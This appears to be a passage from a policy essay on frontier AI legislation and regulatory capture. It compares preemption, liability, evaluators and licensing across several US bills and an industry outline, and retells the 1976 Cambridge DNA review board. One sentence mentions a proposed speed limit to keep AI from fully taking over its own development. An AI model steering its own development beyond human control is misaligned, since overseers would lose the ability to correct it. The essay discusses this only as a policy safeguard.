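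Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which an industry has reduced the benefits of a rule that still does more good than harm. Repeal makes sense for strong capture, but for weak capture it would throw away the remaining benefits, so it is better to repair the rule. The book's contributors study several ways to do this, including consumer advocates whose job is to argue against the industry before regulators.

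### Who is heard

The public can already comment on most federal rules, but technical detail carries more weight than the number of comments. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments from their own study of AI proposals as too short to contain much substance, and individuals had written four fifths of them. Someone who objects to a risk without offering technical detail is unlikely to feel that anyone listened.

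In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Others considered the risk small, but many of them hoped to do the research, so residents had a reason to doubt their reassurances. In July the city council halted the riskier experiments, and the city then appointed a review board of residents.

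None of the board's members worked on recombinant DNA. They included an engineer and a heating-oil dealer who had once been mayor. They heard scientists on both sides, had them question one another in a mock trial, and spent months learning enough biology to follow the argument. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with precautions somewhat stricter than the federal guidelines, and the council made the recommendations law in February.

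A resident who distrusted Harvard could therefore rely on neighbors who had examined the evidence and had nothing to gain from the laboratory. The law did not drive the science away. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, and companies there could cite settled rules.

This is only one case, in a city full of scientists, and no one measured whether residents would have accepted the laboratory without the board. The board's members could also build on federal guidelines that experts had already written. Seven months passed between the halt and the new law, and some AI developers now release several models in that time. A similar board for AI would therefore do better to review the standards that models must meet than to review each model.

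### What the backers give up

If a company asks for a safety rule together with a favor for itself, removing the favor is a simple way to find out how much it wants the rule. The most disputed favor in the federal bills has been preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft's version. The advocacy group Public Citizen called that draft a "disastrous proposal" that big technology companies were celebrating, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but thought the preemption made it do more harm than good.

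The July FRONTIER Act preempted state law more narrowly, barring new state duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. It was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In their September letter, ARI and its allies told senators that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

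By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The shift may make it harder to keep Obernolte's support. He had co-led the July bill but had not formally joined the revised one, though he and Trahan were still talking. Companies may also have to follow different rules in different states, which is hardest for small companies unless the rules exempt them.

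Critics have called Amodei's request for government help with talks between rivals about the pace of AI development a bid for a cartel. A law can make such talks unnecessary by having the government set the limit. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would do this by giving that power to CAISI. Rivals would not have to agree on anything, so they would need no exemption from antitrust law. They could still save money if a limit held all of them back, and a badly chosen limit could protect whoever was ahead when it began.

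Liability is harder to explain as a favor to large companies, and Erickson faulted Amodei for leaving it out. State legislators mostly avoided liability after the veto of California's SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that three later state bills had dropped developer liability and concentrated on transparency. The SAFE AI Act would bring it back by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

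A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most 5%, and the prospect of paying would deter it much less than if it had to cover the full amount. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents, and in 1957 it capped the industry's liability because companies would not build plants without a cap. Compulsory insurance could help with AI, though insurers may refuse to cover a disaster whose cost they cannot estimate.

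An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a rule again, but its effect depends on which part expires. If the June draft had become law, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress acted, so the companies would have had to ask Congress to renew the benefit. If the safety duties had expired instead, the companies would only have had to wait for them to lapse. The federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons ended that way in 2004, when Congress let it expire after 10 years. A suspicious legislator should therefore put expiry dates on favors to industry and review duties regularly instead.

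Emergency powers are a separate case because the government is the party people may distrust. The July FRONTIER Act let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The time limits give a developer some protection against an official with a grudge, but they also mean the Secretary must renew the restriction every three months if a danger lasts for years.

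### Four proposals compared

The three bills and Amodei's November outline differ most on who would do the checking. For the FRONTIER Act, the table uses the July text for details that Trahan's revision is not known to have changed. One of the outline's five principles is a speed limit meant to keep AI from fully taking over its own development.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei's outline |
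|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden | Developers in three tiers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who checks | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside testers, auditors and evaluators inside companies |
| Who decides | Commerce Department, which could block dangerous models but would set no binding safety standards | Commerce Department, which would have to approve a model before release | Commerce Department, which would set standards and could block models or limit growth in their abilities | Government, which could block risky training |
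| Who is heard | Anyone who comments on draft rules, and expert panels on verifiers' licenses | Experts, companies and researchers, whom the sponsor says he consulted | Experts and safety leaders, whom the sponsors asked for advice | No principle gives the public a role |
| What companies give up | Preemption of stronger state laws | Preemption of stronger state laws | Preemption of stronger state laws, and freedom from liability for some harm | Some speed; no principle covers liability or state laws |

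In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, welcomed AI companies' interest in regulation and praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, but wanted a law to require them. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, argued for compulsion more bluntly, saying in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill was built so that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

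The SAFE AI Act requires the least trust of the proposals. Its evaluators would work for the government, and the companies would gain neither preemption nor an agreement among themselves. Its weaknesses are its placement in the Commerce Department and, as with the other proposals, the lack of an obvious role for ordinary people.

### Redrafting a licensing proposal

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. The table covers a plain five-clause proposal that a leading developer might send Congress now. It lists who, apart from the public, would gain from each clause and how a legislator who distrusted the developer might rewrite it.

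| Original clause | Who gains | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations needs a license, and each application costs $10 million | Established developers, who can easily afford the fee | The fee is 0.1% of what the applicant spent on the model, and the agency can move the threshold either way according to tests |
| The applicant chooses and pays an approved evaluator | The applicant, and lenient evaluators | The agency assigns evaluators at random, pays them from the fees and repeats some of their tests |
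| The Commerce Department issues licenses on the advice of a panel of leading developers | The developers on the panel | An independent agency issues licenses, developers give evidence in public, and a board of residents reviews the standards |
| The law replaces state rules, and courts presume that a licensed developer was careful | Every licensed developer | States may set stricter rules, and a license is no defense in court |
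| Developers may agree among themselves to slow down | Whoever is ahead | The agency sets any limit on pace, which expires after a year unless new evidence supports it |

Under the first change, a small applicant with a $100 million model would pay $100,000 instead of $10 million. If a proper evaluation costs $10 million whatever the size of the developer, larger developers or taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $9.9 million. The larger developers will object, and taxpayers may wonder why they are paying to test a private company's product.

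Even after the redraft, a developer that is good at safety would benefit if its rivals failed the tests. Companies that release open-weight models would probably find a license harder to get, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In a column against regulatory capture, which The Patriot Post also ran, Erickson names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. He argues that Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend the company. But if open models are harder to control, there is a safety reason to treat them more strictly. A legislator could ask the agency to publish the test results behind each refusal, so that outsiders could see whether it refused the license because of the danger or to protect an incumbent.

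The legislator should then ask the developer whether it still supports the bill. If it does, and the bill has a real chance of passing, its support is now better evidence that the rule is needed, because it has less to gain than it did from the original. If it does not, the legislator should ask which change it objects to. A company that objects only to the random choice of evaluators may have a fair worry about trade secrets, while one that withdraws its support over state laws and liability was probably asking mainly for protection. The developer would also help its case by listing its own gains at the start, since suspicious listeners often respond better when a company admits its motive.

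### Independent but still weak

Even when someone other than the developers pays an evaluator, it still depends on them for access. There are only about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one loses about a fifth of the field, including experience that makes its advice valuable. A law can guarantee access to records, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done by letting verifiers see unredacted records at any time, but it cannot easily guarantee that the company's engineers will explain them.

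Money can also reach experts indirectly. Erickson expects the experts who advise a federal agency to come from charities whose donors own shares in Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such a connection could leave an agency with very few people who understand the models. The July bill instead required verifiers to disclose their sources of funding and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence. But lawmakers may not act on the problems these reports reveal.

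A rule free of industry influence can still fail. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill relied heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, yet created the office in a single line of its definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and changes to models. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a blueprint's requirement for CAISI to assess models would have force only if the agency had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release.

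Delay can do as much damage as a lack of staff. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If the forecasts of rapid progress that helped prompt the bill are right, the models it covers will be very different from the ones its sponsors had in mind.

The hardest problem is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. The Washington Examiner article arguing for private verifiers acknowledges that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit and an instrument to measure whether a factory exceeded it. Until AI evaluators have a comparable limit and instrument, an honest evaluator may have to report that a model passed every available test but could still be dangerous.
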